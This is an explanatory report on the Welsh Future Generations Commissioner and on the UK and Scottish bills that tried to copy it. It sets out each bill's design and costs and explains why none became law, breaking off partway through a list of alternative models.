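# The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales as a model for UK and Scottish law

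## What did Wales create that others want to copy?

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (the Welsh Act) requires the Welsh Government, councils, health boards and other public bodies in Wales to take account of people not yet born when they plan their work. It also created an independent Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (the Welsh Commissioner), who advises those bodies and can review what they do. The National Assembly for Wales, now the Senedd, passed the Act in 2015, and the Act's main duties took effect in April 2016.

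Legislators elsewhere in Britain have since tried to copy it. Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, first introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill in the UK Parliament in October 2019, but it has not become law. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament (MSP), introduced a Scottish bill in March 2025, and MSPs rejected it by 91 votes to 25 in January 2026. Each bill would have copied some parts of the Welsh model and left out others.

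### The duty and the goals

Section 3 of the Welsh Act begins: "Each public body must carry out sustainable development." The section requires each body to set and publish "well-being objectives" that will maximise its contribution to seven national goals, and to take all reasonable steps to meet them. The body chooses its own objectives, but must publish with them a statement explaining why they serve the goals, what steps it will take, how it will fund those steps each year and when it expects to meet the objectives. It then reports on progress annually. Welsh ministers must set their own objectives within six months of each Senedd election.

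By 2025 the duty covered 56 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). They include the Welsh ministers, every council, the National Library, the fire and rescue authorities and Transport for Wales. The Commissioner's staff analysed 238 objectives and 2,155 steps towards them that year.

The seven goals are:

- a prosperous Wales, meaning a productive, low-carbon society that respects environmental limits and offers fair work;
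- a resilient Wales, where "resilient" refers mainly to nature: biodiversity, and ecosystems healthy enough to adapt to change;
- a healthier Wales, in physical and mental well-being and in people's understanding of what benefits future health;
- a more equal Wales, in which people can fulfil their potential whatever their background;
- a Wales of cohesive communities that are attractive, viable, safe and well connected;
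- a Wales of vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language, which includes heritage, the arts and sport;
- a globally responsible Wales, which considers whether what it does at home may also contribute to well-being elsewhere.

The Act does not rank its seven well-being goals, and a public body must work towards all of them, including those far from its ordinary business. A fire authority, for example, has to consider its contribution to the Welsh language.

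Ministers measure the country's progress against national indicators and milestones, and publish a report on them every year. They must also publish a report on likely future trends within twelve months of an election. The objectives of individual public bodies are only loosely linked to these national measures. The Auditor General for Wales pointed out, in evidence quoted in the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), that public bodies do not have to use the indicators to monitor their own progress. They also choose their own timescales, with some objectives running for more than a decade and others for five years or less.

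### The five ways of working

The goals describe a destination. The sustainable development principle, in section 5, governs how a body sets its objectives and pursues them. It must seek to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs", a formula that comes from the United Nations' Brundtland Commission of 1987. To do so it must take account of five things, which Welsh officials call the five ways of working:

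- long term: balancing short-term needs against the ability to meet later ones, especially where a quick answer may do lasting harm;
- prevention: how spending on stopping problems, or on keeping them from getting worse, could help meet objectives;
- integration: how the body's objectives affect each of the goals, each other and the objectives of other bodies;
- collaboration: how working with others, or across its own departments, could help;
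- involvement: the importance of involving people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the population.

A public body must "take account of" these things and "seek" to protect future generations, but it does not have to guarantee any result for them. Dr Caer Smyth told the Senedd committee that these are procedural duties. A court could examine them through judicial review, in which a judge considers whether a public body reached its decision lawfully, but the scope for this is sometimes limited. A council that properly weighed the long term and then chose the short-term option would have a good defence. Environmental groups told the same committee that nobody had yet used the Act to challenge a public body's decision successfully.

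### The Commissioner

Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner after consulting the Senedd through a committee. The term is seven years, which is longer than any one government's mandate. Sophie Howe was the first Commissioner. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023 and will serve until 2030, according to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can* briefing (2026). The Commissioner's general duty is to promote the sustainable development principle, act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs, and monitor how far public bodies are meeting their objectives.

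Most of the Commissioner's work is giving advice, which nobody has to follow. The Commissioner may advise any public body, the Auditor General, the local boards that bring public services together in each area, and anyone else who wants to contribute to the goals. In 2024-25 the office answered 540 requests, nearly half of them from bodies under the duty.

The Commissioner has a stronger power under section 20, the formal review. The Commissioner can review one body or several at once, require them to hand over relevant information unless another law forbids it, and recommend changes, and must publish the report. In May 2020, the office used this power, working with Cardiff University, to examine how far the Act had informed public bodies' purchasing, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Monitoring and Assessing* page.

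Under section 22, a body that receives a recommendation from a review must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on a different course of action. It must publish its response whether or not it complies, and if it does not, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative it proposes. British lawyers and officials often call this kind of rule "comply or explain". The exceptions are wide and the body itself judges whether its reason is good, so the pressure to comply comes from having to put a refusal in writing.

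The Commissioner also publishes a Future Generations Report, which assesses what public bodies should improve, at least a year before each Senedd election. The 2025 report contains 50 recommendations. Public bodies must take the report into account when they next set or revise their objectives, but the duty to take all reasonable steps applies only to recommendations from a formal review.

The Act does not allow the Commissioner to overturn or suspend a decision, fine a public body or prosecute anyone. It also does not expressly empower the office to take a body to court, and the Senedd committee asked the next Welsh Government to consider adding that power. Walker told the committee that the Act was meant to work through behaviour and shared responsibility "rather than compliance through sanctions", and that any reform should protect this.

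### Who pays, and how much

The Commissioner is not legally a servant of the Crown, but the office depends on ministers, who pay it what they "think appropriate", approve the number of staff, and can dismiss a Commissioner they consider unfit, or unable or unwilling to do the job. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Statutory Estimate 2021-22* (2021) explains that the Commissioner submits a budget estimate each year, which ministers examine and may modify before it goes to the Senedd. Ministers also come first on the Act's list of public bodies, so the people the Commissioner monitors most closely control the office's budget. The Senedd committee found that an accounting problem was stopping the office from carrying over reserves to fund its reviews, and recommended that the Senedd take over both the appointment and the funding in the longer term.

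The office is small. It had about 27 staff in 2023-24, who cost almost £1.8 million, according to the costings for Boyack's bill in the Scottish Parliament Social Justice and Social Security Committee's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill*. Professor Calvin Jones, a witness on the Welsh experience, told the committee that the office received around £4 million a year out of a devolved budget of £30 billion. His figure looks high, because the 2023-24 pay bill was less than half that amount and the Welsh Government gave the office £1.48 million in 2018-19, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019). The £4 million is safer treated as a rough upper estimate. Even at that level, the office would cost about £1 in every £7,500 that the Welsh Government spends.

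### The Auditor General

The Act gives a separate job to the Auditor General for Wales, who already audits the country's public bodies. Under section 15, the Auditor General must examine every public body at least once between elections and report the results to the Senedd. Because Senedd terms are falling from five years to four, the auditors will have a year less to complete each round of examinations.

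The Auditor General's examination is the only outside inspection that the law guarantees for all 56 bodies. The Commissioner has discretion over which bodies to review and, with 27 staff, will not review most of them in any given year. The Auditor General examines only whether a body followed the sustainable development principle in setting its objectives and taking steps towards them. The Commissioner is responsible for monitoring whether bodies meet those objectives.

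The Commissioner's and Auditor General's jobs overlap in practice, and their offices have agreed who does what in a memorandum of understanding. Anyone copying the model could divide the roles differently, and the Auditor General told the Senedd committee that someone designing them from scratch might well do so.

### Four parts that a copy can keep or drop

Stripped of its local detail, the Welsh model has four working parts.

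1. A duty on public bodies. The Welsh version makes them set objectives and pursue them. A lighter alternative is a duty to have "due regard" to future generations, which means considering their interests properly when making a decision, with no obligation to achieve anything for them.
2. Definitions or goals, which tell bodies what the duty is about. Wales has both a definition of sustainable development and seven goals. A law with a definition alone is shorter and leaves more to interpretation.
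3. An independent office to advise, review and recommend. This is the most visible part, and it brings a permanent cost.
4. Audit, in the sense of a regular examination by a body that already has the staff and the authority to inspect.

A legislature can adopt some of these without the others, but they depend on one another. A commissioner can only campaign if public bodies have no legal duty to be held to. If the law leaves out audit, a body is checked only if the commissioner chooses to review it.

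### Why copying takes two laws

The Welsh Act binds devolved bodies, which answer to the Senedd and the Welsh Government. It does not apply to the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence or the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits in Wales. Policing is not devolved either, so the Act mentions chief constables only to require local boards to invite them to take part.

The Scottish Parliament at Holyrood has similar but not identical limits on its powers. It can legislate for the Scottish Government, councils and health service, but not on matters that the devolution settlement reserves to Westminster, such as defence and most taxation. For bodies that work on both sides of the border, Boyack's bill therefore covered only their non-reserved functions in Scotland. Westminster could in theory legislate for everyone, but by convention it does not normally legislate on devolved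 matters without the devolved parliament's consent. A law for UK departments and other non-devolved bodies therefore has to come from Westminster, and a law for devolved Scottish bodies from Holyrood.

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* had an advantage over both copies because it began as a government bill, according to the Senedd's page on the Act. Jeff Cuthbert introduced it as a Welsh minister, whereas Bird and Boyack each brought a bill as an individual member. The UK and Scottish parliaments differ considerably in how they treat such bills.

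At Westminster these are private members' bills, and most of them run out of time before the Commons ever votes on them. A bill must pass a debate on its principles, detailed scrutiny and a final vote in both the Commons and the Lords. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves private members' bills about thirteen Fridays in a normal session. An opponent can keep talking until the sitting ends, and supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs turn up to back them. A bill that starts in the Lords often gets through that House, but it then needs an MP to adopt it and waits behind bills that MPs introduced earlier. If it would create new public spending, as a commissioner's office does, it also needs a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. A bill that is unfinished when the session closes lapses, and its sponsor has to start again.

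At Holyrood, the hard work on a Member's Bill comes at the beginning. An MSP normally publishes a draft proposal, consults on it, and then lodges a final proposal, which needs the support of at least 18 other MSPs from across the parties. Boyack took more than two years to get from her draft proposal to a bill. After that, the bill has a better claim on parliamentary time than it would at Westminster. At Stage 1, a committee takes evidence and reports, and the whole Parliament votes on the bill's general principles. If the government opposes a Member's Bill, it is usually voted down at this stage, in a recorded vote. Bills that pass are amended in committee at Stage 2 and go to a final vote at Stage 3, though a bill with significant costs cannot go past Stage 1 without a financial resolution, which only a minister can propose. Any bill still in progress at an election falls.

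## What would Lord Bird's bill have done, and why is it not law?

Lord Bird introduced his Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill (the Bird bill) in the House of Lords four times between 2019 and 2022, and two MPs introduced matching bills in the Commons. The Bird bill would have given UK government departments and other non-devolved bodies a duty like the Welsh one, with a route to the courts that Wales lacks. Neither House voted it down. The 2021-22 version passed the Lords, but no version reached second reading in the Commons, where MPs debate and vote on a bill's principles.

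| Introduced | Sponsor | Furthest stage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2019 | Lord Bird | First reading, a formality | General election |
| 8 January 2020 | Lord Bird | Second reading in the Lords | Pandemic, then end of session |
| 24 March 2020 | Caroline Lucas MP (Green) | First reading in the Commons | Pandemic, then end of session |
| 20 May 2021 | Lord Bird | Passed the Lords; first reading in the Commons | End of session |
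| 21 June 2021 | Simon Fell MP (Conservative) | First reading in the Commons | End of session |
| 8 July 2022 | Lord Bird | First reading in the Lords | End of session |

### Preventing poverty

Homeless people have sold Bird's magazine, the *Big Issue*, on the street since 1991. Bird sits in the Lords as a crossbencher, outside the parties. In the second reading debate of March 2020, he told peers that he had spent 25 years helping people who were already in crisis, and had realised only in the previous three or four years that he should have been preventing those crises (official record, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020)). He later said he had joined the Lords "to prevent poverty and not to make the poor slightly more comfortable".

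Lord Bird based his case on laws that had gone wrong under both main parties. A Conservative government closed the old mental hospitals in the 1980s without providing enough to replace them, and many former patients ended up on the streets or in prison. A Labour government passed the Rent Act 1965 to protect tenants from slum landlords, but in Bird's account landlords then sold up, poor tenants crowded into social housing, and councils had to ration it to the most desperate. He thought a commissioner looking ahead might have caught both mistakes.

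He acknowledged that this argument was politically weak. When a new MP asked him what the bill would do for a constituent who came to her in trouble, he answered "Nothing". He meant that an earlier MP might have prevented the trouble, and he suggested that peers could call the bill the "Hindsight Bill".

The *Big Issue* ran the Today for Tomorrow campaign for the bill. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) helped draft the text. The all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, backed the bill. Before the 2019 election, the magazine asked candidates to sign a pledge to consider future generations. According to the magazine, 561 signed and 72 of them won seats.

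The campaign also got party leaders, including the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, to pledge to consider future generations. The pledge did not commit them to vote for a new law, and Johnson's government later opposed Lord Bird's bill.

### The first two versions

The 2019 bill would have created a single commissioner "to advise, assist and oversee" public bodies, according to its long title (its formal summary) on the UK Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2019) page. Parliament dissolved for the general election about two weeks after the bill was introduced.

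The January 2020 version went further into the private sector. It would have made companies consider how their activities affected the UK's wellbeing, and used public service contracts to promote the same ends. Peers gave it a second reading on 13 March 2020, ten days before the first Covid lockdown.

Caroline Lucas, then the only Green MP, introduced the same measure in the Commons on 24 March under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech asking permission to bring in a bill. In her speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations* (2020), she described a duty on companies "of medium size and above" and a commissioner able to take public bodies to court. Her eleven co-sponsors included Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, SNP, Plaid Cymru and SDLP members. The House agreed without a vote and set second reading for 11 September, but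 it never took place. According to The Big Issue, the pandemic put private members' bills on hold until the next session began in May 2021.

### What changed in 2021

The third version of Bird's bill dropped the duty on companies and the provisions on public service contracts. It replaced the single commissioner with a Future Generations Commission of several people. Its long title added a futures and forecasting report, a bigger role for the government's independent economic forecaster, and a responsible minister in each department.

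Lord Bird's bill could have covered a private company that did public work. The Welsh Act lists the bodies it binds, but clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* defines a public body by what it does. This includes anyone who carries out "functions of public administration" and organisations under the control of those who provide public services. Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, gave the example of a company that runs government properties. The bill excluded both Houses of Parliament and left devolved functions to the devolved governments.

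### Goals and duties

The bill contained no national goals. Under clause 5 the Secretary of State would have held a "national conversation" to identify them, focusing particularly on children and young people, and finished it within nine months of the Act coming into force. Ministers would then have set the goals in regulations and consulted again every five years. Bird put the cost of the consultation at no more than £40,000, which seems very little for engaging communities across the country.

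Clause 6 of the Bird bill opened with the same sentence as the Welsh duty, and each body would again have set its own objectives. The Welsh Act requires bodies to take all reasonable steps towards their objectives, but the bill would have required bodies to meet them, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised a body to set easy ones.

Clause 7 kept the five Welsh ways of working and added two more: putting resources into long-term planning, and forecasting and managing emerging risks. Government departments would have had six months after each general election or change of Prime Minister to set objectives. Two new Prime Ministers took office within seven weeks in autumn 2022, so under this rule every department would have had two overlapping deadlines.

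Under clause 11, a public body proposing any change in spending, tax or policy would have had to publish a future generations impact assessment looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it did not need one. If the assessment showed harm to the body's objectives, the body would have had to publish a plan to reduce the harm, but it could still have gone ahead with the proposal. National security and defence were exempt.

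### Money and forecasts

Clause 17 would have made each public body sort its draft budget into three kinds of spending. "Prevention" pays for conditions that stop a problem arising. "Present and future spending" is meant to keep an existing problem from getting worse. "Acute spending" deals with a problem's effects and is unlikely to improve matters. For homelessness, building affordable homes might count as the first, help with rent arrears as the second and night shelters as the third. A body that did not increase the share of its budget spent on prevention in a given year would have had to explain why, and the Treasury would have had to justify its own allocation.

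The futures and forecasting report in clause 16 would have been a broader version of the Welsh report on future trends. Within a year of each general election, the Secretary of State would have published an assessment of risks over at least 25 years, including "high-impact, low-probability risks", and each department's plans for dealing with them. The report would have had to take account of advice from climate and biodiversity bodies and the views of people aged 11 to 25. Bird's notes link the report to preparing for "existential risk" and criticise the government's National Risk Register for covering only the next two years.

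The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, would have used that report to advise the Treasury on financial risks to future generations. Under clause 20, it would also have estimated the likelihood of a severe downturn and of "total economic collapse". Under clause 19, it would have judged whether the country was on course to meet its wellbeing milestones.

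### Who would have kept watch

The bill spread oversight across several institutions:

- The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, could have examined public bodies and would have reported every five years. This was a power and not a duty, so it was weaker than the Welsh audit.
- A joint committee of six MPs and six peers could have examined any bill for its long-term effects, proposed amendments and held inquiries.
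- One existing minister in each department would have taken on the job of promoting the future generations principle, which is the bill's name for the sustainable development principle.
- A citizens' panel of at least 50 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, would have met for at least two days every three months. The Commission would have had a month to respond to each of its recommendations.

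The Commission's members would have served seven-year terms. The Prime Minister would have appointed them after consulting the leaders of the devolved governments, and only with the approval of both Houses and the relevant committees. Bird's notes describe an expert from each of the four nations and a young person from each devolved nation, but the bill's clauses do not set the number or mix of members. The Secretary of State would have controlled the Commission's funding and staff numbers, much as Welsh ministers do for the Welsh commissioner.

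### The route to court

The Commission's power to review a body and make recommendations follows the Welsh model closely, including the "comply or explain" rule. Clauses 30 to 33 add powers to investigate and go to court, which the Welsh Act lacks. If a department set an objective to reduce child poverty and missed it, for example, the Commission could review the department and recommend changes. Six months later it could investigate whether the department had complied. It would have to give the department at least 28 days to comment before recording a finding that it had broken the law. If the Commission concluded that the department had failed in its duties, it could ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to order the department to follow the recommendations.

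Clause 29, the "comply or explain" rule, would have protected the department if it had given good reasons for refusing a recommendation. Clause 6 had no such exception, so the missed objective could have put the department in breach even if it had explained itself.

Anyone could have used the same law to ask the Commission to investigate or to go straight to court, normally within a year. The court could have imposed a fine, taking the Commission's own guidance into account, payable to the Commission. This was an awkward design because it would have given the Commission a financial interest in winning the cases it brought.

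Bird estimated that the Commission would cost about £2 million a year, the joint committee £486,000 and the citizens' panel up to £107,500. The permanent parts he priced add up to roughly £2.6 million. He gave no figure for the extra work of the OBR or the public bodies, and the public bodies' work would probably have cost more than everything else.

### Through the Lords without amendment

On the third attempt, the bill came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills, which gave it an early debate. Most speakers welcomed it at second reading on 25 June 2021, as Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021) records. A few Conservatives opposed it, and the minister, Lord True, declined to support it, mainly because he thought the new machinery unnecessary.

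Backbenchers had about three minutes each to speak. Several supporters said they would leave the difficult questions for committee stage, where peers go through a bill line by line. These included how the bill would fit with devolution, whether the Prime Minister should appoint the Commission, and whether impact assessments would achieve anything beyond more paperwork. Lord True promised that committee stage would also include a close look at the Welsh experience.

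On 10 November Bird told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak, and peers agreed to skip the committee stage. Supporters of a private member's bill often hold back their amendments because debating them could leave too little time to pass the bill. The tactic worked, and the bill passed its third reading on 4 February 2022. But as a result, a bill with 44 clauses and a new power to take ministers to court left the Lords exactly as Bird had introduced it. The Lords' approval is therefore better evidence that peers supported the bill's aim than that they had carefully judged its design.

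### Stuck in the Commons

Simon Fell, the Conservative MP for Barrow and Furness and vice-chair of the all-party group, had already tried to advance the measure by presenting his own bill, with the same long title as Bird's, on 21 June 2021. In *Why I’m Introducing a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Fell claimed endorsements from eight political parties and more than 100 organisations.

This broad support did not move the bill up the queue. Fell had introduced it as a presentation bill, which any MP can do without a speech or a vote, but such bills wait behind those of MPs who have won a place in the Commons ballot. The Commons listed it for second reading on 10 September, 22 October and 10 December, according to Parallel Parliament, but it did not get one on any of those days.

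Bird's bill took almost nine months to get through the Lords. UK Parliament records that it reached the Commons on 8 February 2022, with Fell as its sponsor there. The Big Issue expected a second reading in March. The last date on the timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* is 6 May, but the bill lapsed when the session closed on 28 April, less than three months after it reached the Commons. A debate alone would not have been enough, because the bill also needed a money resolution.

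Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer who supported the bill, had predicted all this at second reading. He said the minister would offer "lovely words of comfort", and the government would not find time for the bill in the Commons if it got through the Lords. Bird said at third reading that some departments privately favoured the idea, but the government's position did not change.

Lord Bird introduced the bill for a fourth time on 8 July 2022, with the same long title. According to UK Parliament, it got no further than first reading, although the session lasted until October 2023. The election and the pandemic explain the first two failures, but not the third. That attempt failed because ministers did not want the bill, even though it came first in the ballot, had a sponsor from the governing party and passed the Lords without difficulty.

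### Labour's promise

A government that supported the bill could have made it law. Labour promised a future generations wellbeing bill in its 2019 manifesto but lost the election. Its frontbench in the Lords still backed Bird's bill at second and third reading, and Lord Watson of Invergowrie, speaking for the party at second reading in 2021, reminded peers of the manifesto promise.

The last of Bird's four bills had failed about nine months before Labour won power in July 2024, so the new ministers had no bill to adopt. Keeping the 2019 promise would require a new bill, and ministers could provide the Commons time and money that Bird and Fell could not.

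## What did Scotland propose, and why did its parliament say no?

Scotland produced two proposals with almost the same name. The Scottish Government promised a wellbeing and sustainable development bill in 2021, consulted on it in December 2023 and then decided not to legislate. Sarah Boyack, an opposition Labour MSP, published a draft proposal in December 2022 and introduced the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill (the Boyack bill) in March 2025. The Government first backed the Boyack bill instead of its own, then opposed it, and MSPs voted it down in January 2026.

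### The Government's promise

The SNP and the Scottish Greens both promised a bill of this kind in their 2021 manifestos, according to STV News' *MSP 'deeply disappointed' over lack of support for wellbeing Bill*. After the SNP won the election, ministers wrote in their annual programme that they would "bring forward" the bill. By September 2023 they promised only to "continue to explore" it, and a year later they left it out of the programme. These dates come from Scotland's International Development Alliance's *Wellbeing & sustainable development*, a timeline by a network that had campaigned for the law since 2020.

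The Government's bill would have strengthened the National Performance Framework, a set of goals that Scottish ministers introduced in 2007. It has 11 national outcomes and 81 indicators to measure them. Under the Community Empowerment (Scotland) Act 2015, public bodies must "have regard to" the outcomes, but Holyrood's finance committee found in 2024 that the framework's influence was "patchy and mixed". Several major documents, including the Scottish Budget, made no explicit or meaningful reference to the framework, according to SPICe Spotlight's *What's Changing in Scotland's National Performance Framework and Why It Matters* (2026).

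In the December 2023 consultation, ministers suggested a tougher duty, close to the Welsh one, under which bodies would make decisions in a way that maximised their contribution to wellbeing and sustainable development. They also asked whether Scotland should have a future generations commissioner. Most of the 180 respondents wanted legal definitions of wellbeing and sustainable development, but fewer than half supported a commissioner, and many were unsure or did not answer.

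Ministers then dropped their own bill and said they would support Boyack's, according to Cook's briefing for MSPs, *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill*. In January 2025 the Deputy First Minister instead announced a reform of the framework. By August 2025 the Government opposed Boyack's bill because it thought the reform could achieve the same aims without a new law.

Boyack's own consultation had gone better, with 38 of the 39 organisations and 50 of the 57 individuals who replied supporting her proposal at least in part. At least 18 Labour, Liberal Democrat and Conservative MSPs then signed it, which was enough for her to introduce a bill. She complained that SNP and Green members were "nowhere to be seen".

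### What the Boyack bill would have done

Section 1 of the Scottish Parliament's *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025) would have made public bodies "have due regard for the need to promote wellbeing and sustainable development". Boyack took the wording from Britain's public sector equality duty under the Equality Act 2010. That duty requires officials to gather enough evidence to understand a decision's likely effects and to consider those effects before they decide. Each body could have chosen how to show it had done this, and Boyack expected some to write impact assessments.

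The duty would have been hard to enforce in court. The UK Environmental Law Association's Scottish group told MSPs that challenges to "due regard" decisions "usually fail", because a body only has to show that it thought about the matter, even if it gave the matter little weight.

For its definition of sustainable development, the bill adapted the Brundtland Commission's formula, which the Welsh Act also uses, and replaced "needs" with "wellbeing": development should improve people's wellbeing now without compromising that of later generations. The bill defined wellbeing as people's ability to enjoy six things:

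- personal dignity, including respect for their choices and beliefs;
- freedom from fear, oppression, abuse and neglect;
- good physical, mental and emotional health;
- meaningful activity, such as work, education and recreation;
- an adequate standard of living, including affordable housing, food, clothes and energy;
- access to the natural environment "for health, leisure and relaxation".

Nature appears on this list only as something for people to use. Planners, environmental lawyers and Oxfam Scotland objected that the bill did not mention environmental limits, which were part of the Brundtland Commission's idea of sustainable development. Boyack said she would consider adding them.

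The Scottish commissioner would have been more independent of ministers than the Welsh one. Parliament would have nominated the commissioner for a single term of up to eight years, and removing the commissioner would have required the votes of two-thirds of all MSPs. The office would have answered to the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body, the group of MSPs that runs the Parliament, whereas Welsh ministers appoint and fund the Welsh commissioner.

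The commissioner's main power would have been to investigate. If a health board closed a rehabilitation clinic to save money, for example, the commissioner could have examined whether the board had considered the long-term effects. Anyone who refused to give evidence or hand over documents would have faced penalties. The commissioner would then have reported to Parliament, made recommendations and, if necessary, required the board to reply in writing. But the board could have replied that it would do nothing, as long as it gave reasons. If the board did not reply, the commissioner could only have publicised that.

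This was weaker than the Welsh "comply or explain" rule, because the Boyack bill required an answer but no action.

### What it left out

The bill had no national goals, and public bodies would not have set their own objectives. A parliamentary official who worked on the bill told the Social Justice and Social Security Committee, which examined it at Stage 1, that Boyack had considered the Welsh model but doubted it would transfer well. Scotland's public sector is much bigger than Wales's, and a commissioner would need far more staff to look at every body's objectives. The bill's costings covered 131 public bodies and 32 councils, about three times the Welsh total.

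The difference in size is real. But without the goals and objectives, a commissioner could have asked whether a body had thought about the future, but could not have held it to any published commitments. The Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland pointed out that even the stricter Welsh law had not produced the intended system-wide change, a finding by the Auditor General for Wales that MSPs heard repeatedly.

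Scotland also could have used its existing national outcomes in place of the Welsh goals. The Royal Town Planning Institute Scotland wanted the bill to do this. Scotland's International Development Alliance and Oxfam Scotland suggested moving the 2015 Act's duties into the bill and strengthening them. Either change would have given public bodies one duty instead of two. As introduced, the bill did not mention the outcomes, which made it easy for the Government to describe it as duplication.

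### How much support was there?

The committee's call for views in summer 2025 drew 41 responses through its website. Of these, 34 wanted wellbeing and sustainable development to be primary considerations in policymaking, 28 supported a commissioner and 25 supported the "due regard" duty. Respondents' reasons for wanting change included the climate and biodiversity crises, the growing use of artificial intelligence and the short-term pressures of elections and annual funding.

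The figure of 28 out of 41 is weak evidence of wider support. People who respond to a call for views usually care about the subject already, and Scotland's International Development Alliance (2025) and its fellow campaigners had circulated suggested answers. The Government's consultation drew more than four times as many responses, and fewer than half favoured a commissioner. Even among those who wrote to the committee in support of the bill's aims, nearly half questioned how it fitted with the National Performance Framework or existing duties.

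### Costs and savings

The bill's financial memorandum estimated that the commissioner's office would cost £675,732 to £1.747 million a year to run, with four to 15 staff. Setting it up would have cost a further £298,467 to £595,201. The highest estimate of running costs would have added about a tenth to the £16.6 million that the Parliament budgeted for its existing commissioners and similar officeholders in 2025-26.

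That cost is low for a national watchdog, but the proposed office might have been too small for its job. The Welsh commissioner's office had about 27 staff for roughly a third as many public bodies, and the economist Calvin Jones told MSPs that even this was too few to give detailed guidance.

The economist Professor David Bell thought the memorandum had "significantly underestimated" the cost to everyone else. Boyack's team had used an earlier law about Scotland's islands to estimate the cost of learning about the new duty. Bell argued that the islands law was much narrower, while this bill was meant to change how public bodies work. He also said the memorandum assumed that these bodies already had the data to judge whether policies worked and could easily take preventive action.

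The figures support Bell. The memorandum allowed £14,208 a year for all 32 councils, or £444 each. Excluding the commissioner's costs, it allowed about £500 a year for each of the 131 bodies in the rest of the public sector. That would pay for a few days of an official's time, but not for one serious impact assessment. Historic Environment Scotland and the Care Inspectorate both warned that they might need more money or staff.

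Boyack answered that the law would save money in the long run. The memorandum cited the Christie Commission, a 2011 inquiry into Scottish public services, which found that "as much as 40 per cent" of spending on them went on problems that prevention could have avoided. This is a reason to spend more on prevention, but it does not show that a commissioner would save any of the money. The memorandum did not estimate how much of this spending a duty to have "due regard" would prevent. The committee accepted only that the bill had the potential to produce savings.

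### Would it duplicate other laws?

By February 2024, 26 Acts of the Scottish Parliament already referred to sustainable development. The Boyack bill would not have changed what it meant in any of them, so some bodies would have worked with several meanings of the term. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency, for example, already had duties to protect the environment and to act in the way it considered most sustainable. Aberdeenshire Council saw much of the bill as "a potential duplication of work".

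Richard Lochhead, the minister responsible, said the bill would create "parallel duties that do not align with the national outcomes". Boyack replied that public bodies were not putting the framework into practice, and that the duty, definitions and guidance in her bill would help them do so. Both had a point, since the existing duty was weak but a second duty to consider much the same things might also have been ignored. Dr Max French, an academic who supported reform, told the committee that public bodies had no guidance on how to "have regard" to the outcomes. A commissioner could have written guidance on the new duty, but the bill did not give the office the job of writing guidance on the existing one.

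The children's commissioner objected that the proposed commissioner's work would overlap with her own. Both could have reviewed law and policy, promoted good practice and carried out investigations, and a decision about schools or child poverty could easily have interested both. The children's commissioner cannot investigate when doing so would duplicate another body's work, but the Boyack bill placed no such restriction on the new commissioner. The wide definition of wellbeing increased the potential overlap because the new commissioner's remit depended on it.

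Boyack said that her commissioner would not compete with other watchdogs but would look across the whole public sector and further ahead. Professor Colin Reid, an environmental lawyer, suggested that the bodies could settle any overlap in written agreements. Welsh commissioners already have such an agreement.

### The rule against new commissioners

The bill also came when the Parliament was becoming reluctant to create new commissioners. MSPs had proposed so many that in December 2024 the Parliament set up a committee to review them. The committee reported in June 2025 that MSPs too often responded to failing public services by creating a commissioner, which could be "a quick win for the Government" or a way for a member to promote a cause. On 18 September 2025 the Parliament agreed that it should not create any new "advocacy-type" bodies.

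The review also set tests for any future proposal, two of which mattered most to the Boyack bill:

- "Last resort": the alternatives, such as giving existing bodies more powers or ministers new duties, must have been exhausted and found insufficient.
- "Functional gap": there must be clear and lasting evidence that no body anywhere in the Scottish public sector does the proposed job.

Boyack said her bill fitted the review's aims because it would make public bodies work together better. The Social Justice and Social Security Committee decided that the bill failed both tests, because witnesses had suggested alternatives that nobody had tried and the proposed remit overlapped with those of other bodies.

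The committee's case on the "last resort" test was strong, though a government can always make that test harder to pass by promising a reform. Its case on the "functional gap" was weaker. It listed eight bodies whose work might overlap with the new commissioner's, but acknowledged that it had not analysed the overlap. Two watchdogs can cover the same subject and still do different jobs, and none of the eight bodies has the specific job of representing future generations. French told the committee that Scottish law contained no general requirement to consider future generations, beyond a limited duty in a 2020 Act on consumer protection.

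### Six ways to do it

Many of the alternatives came from an options paper that French co-wrote for Carnegie UK, Oxfam Scotland, Scotland's International Development Alliance and the Wellbeing Economy Alliance Scotland. It compared six models:

1. a Future Generations Commissioner;
2. responsibilities shared among several existing watchdogs;
3. a stronger role for Audit Scotland, which audits public bodies;
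4. representation within Parliament;
5. an advisory council appointed by the government;
6. an independent advisory board or "Wellbeing Roundtable".

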